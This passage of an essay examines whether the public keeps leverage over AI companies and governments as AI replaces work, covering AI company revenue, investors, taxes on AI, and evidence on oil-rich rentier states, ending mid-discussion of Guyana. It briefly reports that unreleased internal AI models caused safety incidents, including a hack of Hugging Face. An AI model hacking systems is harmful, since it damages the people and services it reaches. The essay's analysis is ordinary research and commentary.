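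The speed of the change matters as well, because a cereal factory can't start making computer chips next month, and workers who suddenly lose their wages stop paying their mortgages, which could bring down banks. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a possible spiral in which weak sales reduce profits, companies automate faster to cut costs, and sales fall further. The spiral can become explosive if AI removes jobs faster than new kinds of work and other corrections can make up for the losses. An individual country could also run short of buyers if the owners of its machines lived abroad and spent their money there.

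A slump like this would hurt the rich, so they would have a reason to end it. They could do that by giving people money to spend, but government spending on something else, such as rockets, could end it just as well. Companies need someone to buy their goods, but over the long run the buyers don't have to be the people who lost their jobs.

### Who pays AI companies now

Most of Anthropic's revenue already comes from businesses. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent from usage charges and 20 percent from subscriptions, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). The subscriptions include business plans, so individuals paid less than a fifth of the total. About 48 percent of revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

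OpenAI depends more on individuals. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, split about evenly between business and consumer products, and it has more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion that quarter. If the consumer share of its revenue hadn't changed, consumer products brought in at most $8.4 billion, or about 31 percent, of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined $27 billion. The figure is rough because Anthropic counts all the money customers pay through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

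These breakdowns don't show government revenue separately. Direct government contracts are probably a small part of the total. The Defense Department's 2025 contracts with several leading AI developers were worth up to $200 million each, though governments also buy AI through contractors and cloud companies.

An individual subscriber has much less leverage than a large business customer. OpenAI's consumer revenue is at most about $50 a quarter per paying user, so if 10 million of those users left, the company would lose about 5 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about 25 percent of its revenue, so those five companies could harm it more by leaving than millions of subscribers could.

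Subscribers have even less leverage when computing power is scarce, because if they leave, an AI company can sell the capacity they were using to someone else. In the third quarter, business users who didn't use Anthropic's coding tool spent less than $75 a month on average. The heaviest 5 percent of the tool's business users spent about 20 times as much. If the light users left, Anthropic might be able to serve more of the heavy ones.

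Businesses still buy AI partly to serve human customers, so ordinary people's spending supports more of these sales than the figures show. It also supports advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI's finance chief said the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year after a holiday sales event, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertisers pay to reach people who can buy things, so they would pay much less to reach people with no money, however many hours those people spent talking to ChatGPT.

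### Models that nobody outside can buy

Customers have no direct leverage over a model that a company doesn't sell. Mills reported that in November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Nobody outside the company could test such a model, refuse to buy it or cancel a subscription to it.

Unreleased models can already do harm. Mills reports that they caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping it internal does have the benefit of stopping criminals from renting it.

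A company could also make money from a model without selling access to it. According to Mills, some people think the top companies could keep the most powerful AI in-house while offering products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital that bought a drug designed by such a model could test the drug, but it couldn't find out what else the model was doing.

The company could also use the model to build a better one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

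For now, keeping new models off the market would be expensive. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. If Anthropic stopped releasing models and rivals took half of that revenue, it would lose about $6.8 billion a quarter. This gives customers indirect influence over the company, because it has to keep selling them recent models.

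Customers would lose their hold on AI companies if the companies could earn more by using their best models themselves than by renting them out. Suppose an hour of computing earns $10 from customers but $15 when the company uses it to design its own drugs. The company would then have a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself, even if it had no worries about safety.

### What investors can demand

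Investors have a great deal of leverage over an AI company that loses money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网, so its $10 billion of revenue covered less than half its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's report that the company "remains far off from profitability." Its sales then stopped growing for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If investors refused to put in more money, OpenAI would have to cut its spending drastically once its reserves ran out.

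Much of the industry also builds with borrowed money. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that growing use of debt to pay for AI could increase risks to financial stability. Large cloud companies have raised much of this money by selling bonds. Lenders could slow data center construction across the industry if they stopped buying those bonds.

Investors might not use this leverage to make AI safer. A shareholder may accept a small risk of disaster for a chance of enormous profits. A lender has more reason to be careful, because it gets the same interest however well the company does but can lose the whole loan if the company collapses. But both would care mainly about disasters that hurt the company, just as the chemical plant's owner cared mainly about its own $10 million.

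This leverage passes the necessity test because it doesn't depend on anyone's labor, purchases or taxes. But only people with capital to withhold have it, so it restrains AI companies on the public's behalf only if the public owns a large share of the capital or investors happen to want what the public wants.

Anthropic's investors have less leverage than OpenAI's. According to Mowshowitz, the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. At its present size, it could run for years without new investors. But Nolan reports that it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it may need outside money again if growth falters.

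Anthropic's shareholders can't simply vote out the people in charge. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board, and many of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares. This arrangement could protect a decision to delay a dangerous model from investors who wanted quick profits, but it would equally protect a reckless decision from investors who wanted more caution.

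AI companies would escape most of this pressure if they could pay for their own data centers. An investor who objected could still sell shares, but a falling share price would matter to such a company mainly when it wanted to buy another business or pay its staff in stock. The share price would matter even less if AI had replaced most of the staff.

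## Arguments that rely on taxpayers

A company that could ignore its staff, customers and investors would still have to obey the state. Many people expect the state to side with them against such a company because the state depends on their taxes. This expectation draws on a theory about why rulers began listening to their subjects.

### Why rulers bargain with taxpayers

The *fiscal contract* is the theory that rulers grant representation in exchange for taxes they could not easily collect by force. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced the bargain to war. Kings needed money for armies, and the people who had it wanted a say in return. Kings had to negotiate with merchants and towns where wealth came from trade, but relied more on force where it came from land that peasants worked, as in Russia.

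Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien explained in 1985 why the kind of wealth matters. People who can hide or move their wealth can make a high tax fail, so a ruler gains by finding out what they want.

Suppose merchants trade goods worth £100,000 a year. If the king demands 40 percent by decree, they hide three-quarters of the goods or ship them through a foreign port, and he collects £10,000. If he gives them a parliament that can approve taxes and question his spending, they accept a 20 percent tax and hide only a tenth of the goods, so he collects £18,000, or £8,000 more. Farmers with harvests of the same value can't move their fields, so he has no reason to consult them. Taking 40 percent from them brings in £35,000 after he spends £5,000 on collectors, while a bargain at 20 percent would bring in at most £20,000.

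In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi offered an account of why such bargains last. She described most tax payment as "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. People pay more readily when they believe that the ruler will keep his promises and that their neighbors are paying too, and willing payment costs the ruler much less than collecting taxes by force.

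Today's wage earners have less of this leverage than the merchants had. In most rich countries, employers deduct income tax from wages and send it to the government, so workers can't easily withhold it. The government still collects more tax when people earn more, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, but this doesn't give them leverage over the government.

### Will governments protect jobs to protect their revenue?

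Arguments about AI mostly rely on the government's interest in wages rather than on a threat by taxpayers. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company replaces staff with software, the payroll taxes on those jobs disappear even if the company's profits grow. A government that depends on those taxes would seem to have a strong reason to protect jobs and regulate the companies that threaten them. But *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) agrees with Drago and Laine that states will lose interest in their citizens once AI brings in most of the revenue.

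Governments depend on workers more than they used to. Tax revenue in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, reached a record average of 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024. Personal income tax accounted for half of the growth in revenue between 2011 and 2023, according to the OECD (2025).

Taxes averaged 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a worker in OECD countries in 2025, according to London Loves Business' *Taxes on labour continue to rise across OECD countries* (2026). At that rate, if an employee costs a company $60,000 a year, the government gets about $21,000. If the company replaces the employee with AI that costs $20,000, its profit rises by $40,000, and a 20 percent corporate tax on that brings in $8,000. The government is about $13,000 worse off, before paying any unemployment benefit.

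The government would break even if replacing her added $105,000 to taxable profits. Above that amount, it would have a financial reason to welcome layoffs. If it taxed the profits from AI at 50 percent, the break-even point would fall to $42,000. So the better a government gets at taxing AI, the sooner it loses its financial reason to protect jobs. The argument that governments will defend workers for the sake of revenue is sound only while governments have no good way to tax AI.

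### Do people who pay taxes demand more?

Researchers have directly tested a psychological version of the fiscal contract, in which people watch a government more closely when it is spending their own money.

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) used experiments within a public awareness campaign that reached 1,863 people in Indonesia to compare how they responded to taxes and to windfalls such as resource revenue. People were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*. Researchers who reran the analysis with Paler's data and code reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's database entry *Keeping the Public Purse*.

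Jonathan Weigel studied a real tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016, the provincial government sent property tax collectors to some of 356 neighborhoods, chosen at random. Most residents had never had to pay a formal tax before. The share who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. The share who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent.

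If the tax had affected only the people who paid it, more than four in ten of them would have had to start taking part because of it. It seems more likely that the collectors' visits also affected people who didn't pay. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods came to see the government as more capable and more responsible for public services. This offers some hope for a world without wages, because a state could keep asking everyone for a small tax even if it didn't need the money. But Weigel measured what citizens demanded and didn't show that the government provided it. People can make such demands, for example by filling in evaluation forms, without having any leverage over the government.

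Luis Martínez compared how Colombian municipalities used two sources of revenue. Property tax receipts rose when officials updated the land register, and oil royalties rose and fell with the world oil price. Extra tax revenue improved local education, health and water services much more than extra royalties did. Higher royalties also led to more disciplinary action against local officials. These municipalities elected their mayors, so the source of revenue mattered even where people could vote.

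Other results are less favorable to the theory. Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson ran six experiments in Ghana and Uganda and found little evidence that people cared less about the misuse of oil or aid money than about the misuse of taxes. Alvarado et al. (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, varying where the money came from and how strongly people felt it was theirs. They found that it was easier to strengthen people's sense of ownership over taxes than over windfalls, but many people barely knew that they paid taxes, which weakened the effect.

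Windfalls don't always lead governments to stop taxing. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring Indonesian districts before and after a reform that gave some of them resource revenue. Those districts spent more without lowering local taxes.

These studies give moderate support to the idea that taxes make people more demanding, and weaker support to the idea that governments respond. All of them took place where people still worked and the state still needed many of them, so none shows what a government would do if it did not need any local taxpayers.

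### A budget without wages

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the average breakdown of tax revenue across OECD countries for 2023, the latest year available. Personal income tax supplied 23.7 percent, social security contributions 25.5 percent, taxes on goods and services 31.3 percent and corporate income tax 11.9 percent. Property and other taxes made up the rest.

Some personal income tax comes from pensions, investments and self-employment. In 15 of the 29 countries that provided figures to the OECD (2025), employees' pay supplied between 60 and 80 percent of personal income tax. Suppose a country that raises $100 billion a year gets 70 percent of its income tax from employees' pay and all its social security contributions from wages. Suppose also that AI eliminates nine-tenths of the revenue from wages, and the government replaces it by taxing AI companies.

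| Source of revenue | Now | After AI replaces most work |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and social security on wages | $42 billion | $4 billion |
| Other personal income tax | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Taxes on goods and services | $31 billion | $31 billion |
| Existing corporate tax | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Property and other taxes | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| New taxes on AI companies | $0 | $38 billion |
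| Total | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The budget balances, but the state now depends on different people for its revenue. If five AI companies pay the new taxes in equal shares, each supplies $7.6 billion. One company's board can now deprive the treasury of that amount. Previously, 18 percent of the country's wage earners would have had to stop work for a year to have the same effect.

The $31 billion from taxes on goods and services doesn't make the state need people who live on its payments. If it gives someone $10,000 and gets $1,500 back in taxes when she spends it, it would have $8,500 more without her.

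Governments differ greatly in how much they rely on taxing wages. Personal income tax and social security contributions supply 65 percent of tax revenue in Germany but only 15 percent in Chile, which gets most of its tax revenue from taxes on spending. Chile is still a democracy, so a government can answer to voters without relying heavily on taxes on their pay. However, Chileans earn most of what they spend by working, so their government's revenue still depends on their work.

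Ireland gives some idea of how a government behaves when it depends on a few large companies for tax revenue. It gets 21.5 percent of its tax revenue from corporate tax, and about ten companies, mostly American multinationals, pay more than half of that. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government went to court alongside Apple to avoid taking the money, because it wanted to protect the country's reputation among foreign investors, and lost in 2024. Ireland's elections remained free throughout, but its voters still had jobs and paid most of its taxes.

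### Taxing consumption, then taxing AI

The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could ever raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how much less people work when the tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, the limit is 46 percent of output. If workers receive 10 percent, the limit is below 10 percent of output, even with a tax rate of 95 percent. The economy might have grown so much by then that the tax still raised more dollars than today, but it would pay for a much smaller share of what governments now do.

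In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that governments should move first to taxes on consumption. These reach people who live on investments and, unlike most taxes on capital, don't discourage saving. The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes. They note that it would have to change its tax system more than most rich countries would, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labor.

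In the extreme case of their model, nobody earns wages, and the government raises the consumption tax without limit and shares out the proceeds equally. Everyone lives on a payment from the state and consumes the same amount, while investment continues as before. The model assumes a government that wants to maximize people's welfare and derives the taxes it should choose. It gives no reason to expect such a government once people have nothing the state needs.

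Later, AI systems might own most capital and reinvest nearly all their income, so a tax on consumption would raise little from them. For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the AI's capital, with the revenue paying for everything that people consume. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent a year. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11 percent.

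The AI in this model always pays its taxes. It can't hide its capital, move it abroad or lobby for a lower rate. In Tilly's account, merchants won a say in government because they could do these things.

### Taxes on tokens and robots

Among narrower taxes, Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing AI services when consumers buy them. They oppose taxing robots or computing equipment for now because that would discourage companies from investing.

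Irwin and colleagues propose a consumer tax of this kind on *tokens*, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, which many AI companies charge for. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar spent on tokens. The tax would apply in the customer's country, so countries without their own AI companies could collect it too.

At present such a tax would raise very little, because it would exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined consumer sales are at most about $8.4 billion a quarter, so a worldwide 10 percent tax on them would raise at most about $3.4 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of what the US federal government collects. Irwin and colleagues argue that a tax on tokens would bring in steadier revenue than a tax on computation, because a more efficient model still produces the same number of tokens. But they define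 their tax as a percentage of the bill, so if competition halves the price of a token, the government collects half as much per token.

A government would also struggle to check the count. A company can split the same text into fewer tokens, and some models use hidden tokens to reason before they answer. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to audit the count and tell the government how much tax it is owed. The largest are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build AI themselves or have invested billions in companies that do. Inspectors with full access to the models could check independently, and Irwin and colleagues accept that this would be necessary today because less intrusive methods don't work yet. Companies that run free models on their own machines might escape the tax.

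Ordinary corporate tax may do no better, especially in countries that import their AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like the United Kingdom whose AI belongs to a foreign company. Suppose the company's British branch earns £100 million and spends £80 million running the service. If the parent company charges it £20 million to use the model, the branch reports no profit and pays no corporate tax.

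In the simulation, these license fees grow to 13.1 percent of national output. They are *rent*, meaning income beyond what is needed to keep the AI in use. Corporate tax collects almost none of it. A 15 percent tax on income from robots raises 1.5 percent of output but does not apply to the license fees. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue earned in the country raises 3.7 percent. Together they raise 5.2 percent.

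Wossnig chose the size of the rent rather than estimating it, and AI companies may never earn that much if competition stays strong. But the taxes rank in the same order whether the rent is larger or smaller. The results apply less well to the United States, where many of the owners live and a tax on their wealth could capture the rent.

The gap in the budget example is nearly 13 percent of GDP, about as much as all the rent in Wossnig's simulation. Even the combined taxes would cover only around 40 percent of the gap. To close it, a government would have to take nearly all the rent or tax an AI industry that had become much more profitable.

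Leaving AI untaxed can also let foreign owners acquire much of a country's capital. In the simulation, the foreign owner uses its untaxed income to buy local assets and ends with 69 percent of the capital stock. The 10 percent levy reduces this to 51 percent. These figures assume that the owner spends its income on local assets. If it takes the money out as goods instead, it owns less, but the country has less capital and produces less. A tax on AI could therefore reduce foreign ownership of a country's capital while making its budget more dependent on foreign owners.

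Syed and colleagues would charge companies for the value that their AI and robots add, and use part of the money to cut payroll taxes. This would make people cheaper to employ, which might preserve some jobs. It would also shift government revenue from taxes on workers to charges on machines before the machines had replaced the workers.

### What AI companies could ask for in return

If a state depends on a few AI companies for money, the theory of the fiscal contract predicts that the state will bargain with them. Suppose one of the five companies in the budget example threatens to leave unless its taxes are cut by $2 billion a year for five years. The company pays $7.6 billion a year, which the government would need two years to replace. Refusing could cost the government $15.2 billion, so it would be better off granting the tax cut, which would cost $10 billion.

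The company might ask for weaker safety rules instead. Those would cost the treasury nothing until something went wrong, so a government that cared only about its revenue would agree at once. This is a particular danger of relying on AI taxes to keep AI under control, because the state would be regulating its main source of income.

Governments have some leverage in such a dispute. A company that left would lose its customers in the country and might have to leave its data centers behind, and a rival might take over both. The government could also seize the data centers. These threats work best against companies with close competitors and a lot of equipment in the country, and are weak against a sole supplier that serves the country from abroad.

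A foreign company may also have its own government's support. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce token taxes together, because a market the size of the European Union would be harder to intimidate.

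### Can a legislature still direct the money?

A natural reply is that it doesn't matter who pays the taxes, because elected representatives decide how to spend the money. In most rich countries, pensioners pay much less tax than workers, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. A legislature could tax five AI companies and spend the proceeds on schools and hospitals.

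Legislatures have also survived large changes in taxation. For much of the nineteenth century, the US government relied mainly on tariffs. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) compares the possible effect of AI to the arrival of modern income taxes in the early twentieth century and of value-added taxes later. But people's work ultimately paid for all of these taxes, so this history includes no case like the one in the budget example.

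The reply passes the necessity test, since a legislature can spend money on people who contribute none of it. In that case, the legislature's control of the budget restrains the government, and the fiscal contract helps explain where that control came from. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for 11 years using revenue he raised without its consent. He recalled Parliament in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots.

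Parliament still uses this power in a small way, since Britain's income tax expires every year unless Parliament renews it. Legislatures could make taxes on AI companies expire the same way, so that a president or prime minister who ignored the legislature would soon run out of money.

The rule would work only if the companies stopped paying when the tax expired. Charles had to collect from property owners all over the country, and by 1639 many were refusing to pay. A president who wanted to govern without a legislature would need a deal with only a few AI companies, and could offer them lower taxes or looser rules in exchange for the money.

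## What the evidence on oil states shows

A ruler with oil wells can raise money much more easily than Charles I could. A few companies, often including a state-owned one, pump the oil and sell it abroad, and the government gets its share whether or not most citizens cooperate. Oil states are therefore the closest thing to evidence about how governments behave when they need little from their people.

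Much of these governments' revenue is rent. If a barrel costs $15 to produce, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the other $55 is rent. A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its people. The *political resource curse* is the disputed claim that resource wealth, especially oil, makes governments less democratic or accountable.

People often use the word "curse" for several misfortunes that don't always go together. Saudi Arabia's monarchy has outlasted many others, but oil made Saudis much richer. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for decades before it lost its democracy and its economy collapsed. The evidence differs on whether oil keeps autocracies in power, brings down democracies, makes people poorer or worsens public services, so it helps to treat these as separate questions.

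### From Iran to 113 countries

The idea of the rentier state comes from a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who used the term for states that receive large payments directly from foreign people, companies or governments. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) that most of the essay was about economic development. Mahdavy observed only at the end that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

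Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed this observation into a theory in a 1987 book. They distinguished states that mainly hand out money from states that mainly collect it. Writers in this tradition reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation."

The scholars who argued that oil made autocracies stable mostly studied Middle Eastern countries that had been autocracies long before they had oil. They didn't claim that oil had made these countries autocratic. Iran was a large exception even to the claim about stability, because the shah fell in 1979 despite his oil revenue. The sociologist Theda Skocpol thought oil contributed to his fall because it had let him rule without allying with any independent social class, so he had few defenders when crowds turned against him.

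Michael Ross tested the theory outside the Middle East in 2001. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that those more reliant on fuel exports were less democratic. Hundreds of studies followed.

### Why oil might keep a ruler in power

The best-known explanation is low taxes. A government with enough oil money can tax its citizens' incomes lightly or not at all, and people who pay little may demand less in return. The field studies of taxation in Indonesia, Congo and elsewhere give this some support, as does Eoin McGuirk's study of survey data from 15 African countries, which Ross (2015) describes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* McGuirk found that as resource rents rose, people thought the government was enforcing taxes less strictly, and their demand for democracy fell.

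Governments can also use oil revenue to buy loyalty through government jobs, cheap fuel, free hospitals or favors for powerful families. How much loyalty they can buy depends on the revenue per citizen. A government with $10,000 of oil revenue per citizen each year could abolish income tax and put most working citizens on its payroll, while one with $200 per citizen could buy off only a small elite.

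A third explanation is repression. Oil pays for police and informers, and for generous army salaries that discourage officers from joining a revolt. Basedau and Lay found that oil-wealthy countries stay stable by combining large-scale distribution of oil money with high security spending and protection from foreign powers. They also found that violent conflict was most common at moderate levels of oil revenue per person, perhaps because such countries have enough oil to fight over but too little to keep everyone content.

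The last explanation is that oil slows social change. Countries usually get rich by educating people and moving them into skilled jobs, which gives citizens the means to organize and the confidence to make demands. A country can get rich from oil while most of its people live much as they did before. Ross argued in 2001 that oil-based growth therefore promotes democracy less than other growth does, or not at all.

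Proof that oil prolongs dictatorships would not, on its own, prove that rulers become less accountable when they stop needing taxpayers. Oil money could keep a ruler in power by paying for repression and favors, which he could also fund with taxes. Low taxes and slow social change, however, would protect him because he doesn't need his people's money or skills. Ross reports that cross-country data support the explanation based on taxes and spending, but that the correlations are somewhat fragile.

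### Does oil help autocracies last?

In his 2001 study, Ross measured oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP. This measure tends to be high in poor countries because their GDP is low and they burn little of their own fuel. The United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but used it at home, so Nigeria looked far more dependent on oil. Poverty could therefore explain both the high score for oil and the lack of democracy.

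The other weakness was that he compared countries that differ in many ways besides oil. In a 2008 draft of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo complained that studies like this assume Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. They proposed comparing Venezuela with Colombia, which they considered fairer. The two were one country until 1830, and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. Both had elected governments by the end of 1958, so oil had not obviously held Venezuela back. The comparison looks worse for oil today, because Venezuela's democracy broke down after 1999 and Colombia's survived.

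Haber and Menaldo (2011) gathered data going back as far as 1800 and asked whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found that countries did not, and in many of their tests greater reliance went with more democracy. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined one by one, eight fitted the idea of a resource curse, 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear pattern.

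Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that looking only at countries with oil can't show what oil does. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 35 out of 100, while similar states without oil rise from 20 to 60. Oil looks harmless from the first country alone, but the comparison suggests that country would have scored 25 points higher without oil. This objection applies to the country-by-country half of Haber and Menaldo's study, but not to the other half, which included countries without oil.

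Their second objection was that most of those two centuries contain little information about oil, because no country produced $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Those countries' governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

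Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, non-producers were five times as likely as producers to become democratic.

This is some of the best evidence that revenue matters, because the countries had oil both before and after the change but their governments received most of the money only afterwards. It isn't conclusive, because oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s and a wave of democratization took place around the world in the following two decades. Andersen and Ross think the new wealth helped oil-rich autocrats withstand that wave, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

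The estimated effect is also modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil accounts for perhaps 4.5 percent of the variation over time in the scores of the countries it affects. They believe these models understate oil's effect on autocracies, because the averages include democracies, which oil may not harm. Even so, whether a country becomes democratic depends mostly on factors other than oil.

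Missing data may explain why researchers disagreed for so long. Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any country and year with a gap, which discards many of the autocracies they want to study. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall reran seven studies after filling each gap with several plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, so that the results reflected the uncertainty. The new results largely supported a political resource curse, but only since the nationalizations of the 1970s, and Ross's original 2001 result did not hold up.

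Researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. Several studies, including Haber and Menaldo's, found that a rise in oil income does not make a country less democratic soon afterwards. Others found that countries with high oil income for many years are less likely to become democratic. Both findings can be true, since oil-rich governments often save in good years and borrow in bad ones, so their politics need not follow the oil price. A ruler may also need years of high revenue to build a system for distributing favors.

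Ross reviewed this research in 2015 and concluded that there is robust evidence that oil makes autocracies more durable. He pointed to a meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov, who combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative and nontrivial effect on democracy. But 27 of the 29 studies had dropped incomplete data, and combining studies can't remove a flaw they share. Lall's corrected results also show a curse in recent decades, though, so that flaw probably didn't create the whole effect.

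Smith and Waldner are much less convinced. They point out that since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic. Most African producers made some progress and then stalled, and Southeast Asian producers split between new democracies, such as Indonesia, and lasting dictatorships. An average across these regions therefore describes none of them well.

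Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it is exaggerated even there by *survivorship bias*, the distortion that arises when a dataset includes only the cases that survived. Some of the small Gulf monarchies might never have become independent states without oil and the foreign protection that came with it. If larger neighbors had absorbed four of them, the data would include four fewer oil-rich autocracies, but the people living there would not necessarily have been freer. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a curse.

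This is a strong reason not to expect a little oil to ruin a country's politics. It is less reassuring about governments that hardly need their people at all. If rulers escape public pressure only when they have enormous rents, the effect should appear in the small Gulf monarchies, which have some of the highest oil revenues per citizen in the world. But there are only a few such states, and they also share a region, a history of British protection and rule by royal families, so nobody can say with confidence how much of their durability comes from oil.

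### Does oil bring down democracies?

The evidence that oil destroys democracies is weaker than the evidence that it protects dictators. Ross describes some studies that found oil made democracies more stable, others that found no effect, and a few that found it helped rich democracies but endangered poor ones. Lall found that oil has destabilized democracies since 1980, while Smith and Waldner think it has helped new democracies survive in some regions. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl credited oil with making Venezuelan democracy possible by paying for a settlement among rival groups.

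Oil can also weaken voters' control without ending elections. Ross cites seven studies of local politics, in countries including Brazil, India and the United States, that all found windfalls helped elected officials stay in office. In Brazil, when federal transfers to a town rose by 10 percent, the corruption auditors found there rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the candidates for mayor were less educated. The transfers were not oil money, but like oil money they did not come from local taxpayers.

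Countries that were firmly democratic before discovering oil seem to do better. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 developing countries with a weighted average of countries that had similar politics, incomes and economies beforehand but no comparable oil discovery. Cameroon's comparison was 37 percent Nepal and 30 percent Paraguay, with four other countries making up the rest. About 20 years after the discovery, Cameroon scored −4 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison scored 4.6.

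Most of the countries ended up less democratic than their twins. The important exceptions were India and Colombia, which showed no significant change and were the only ones that were highly democratic beforehand. Gabon became more democratic than its twin, but Masi and Ricciuti attribute this to reforms that followed violent protests.

Two countries are a small sample, and the event in this study was the year when oil discoveries peaked, not the first discovery. After the peak, rulers might fight harder over what was left. The governments of India and Colombia also never came close to relying on oil, and still depended mainly on money from the rest of the economy. In the years before their peaks, rents from all natural resources made up about 2 percent of GDP in India and 7 percent in Colombia, compared with 48 percent in Gabon.

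Norway is a better test because it had been a democracy for decades when it made its first big oil find in 1969. It then became one of the world's largest oil exporters and is still among the most democratic countries. Its governments put most of the oil money into a fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025. Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, they should on average spend only the fund's expected return, now set at 3 percent a year.

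Only domestic politics stops a majority in Norway's parliament from changing that rule. Norway therefore shows that voters and parties can keep control of enormous oil rents. But Norwegians also kept working and paying high taxes, which still fund most of the budget, so their government has continued to depend on them.

### Guyana before and after oil

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, is a harder test because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015. Its two main parties draw their support from different ethnic groups, and whichever wins the most votes takes the presidency and controls the government. Production began in late 2019. Oil now accounts for more than 37 percent of government revenue and 92 percent of exports, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

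At first, Guyana seemed to fit the theory. In December 2018 the government lost a no-confidence vote, which required an election within 90 days, but it delayed the election for more than a year. When it lost the election, officials altered the vote count. President David Granger gave up power only after five months of pressure from foreign governments and a ruling by a regional court. He and his allies may have resisted leaving because they wanted to be in office when the oil money arrived.

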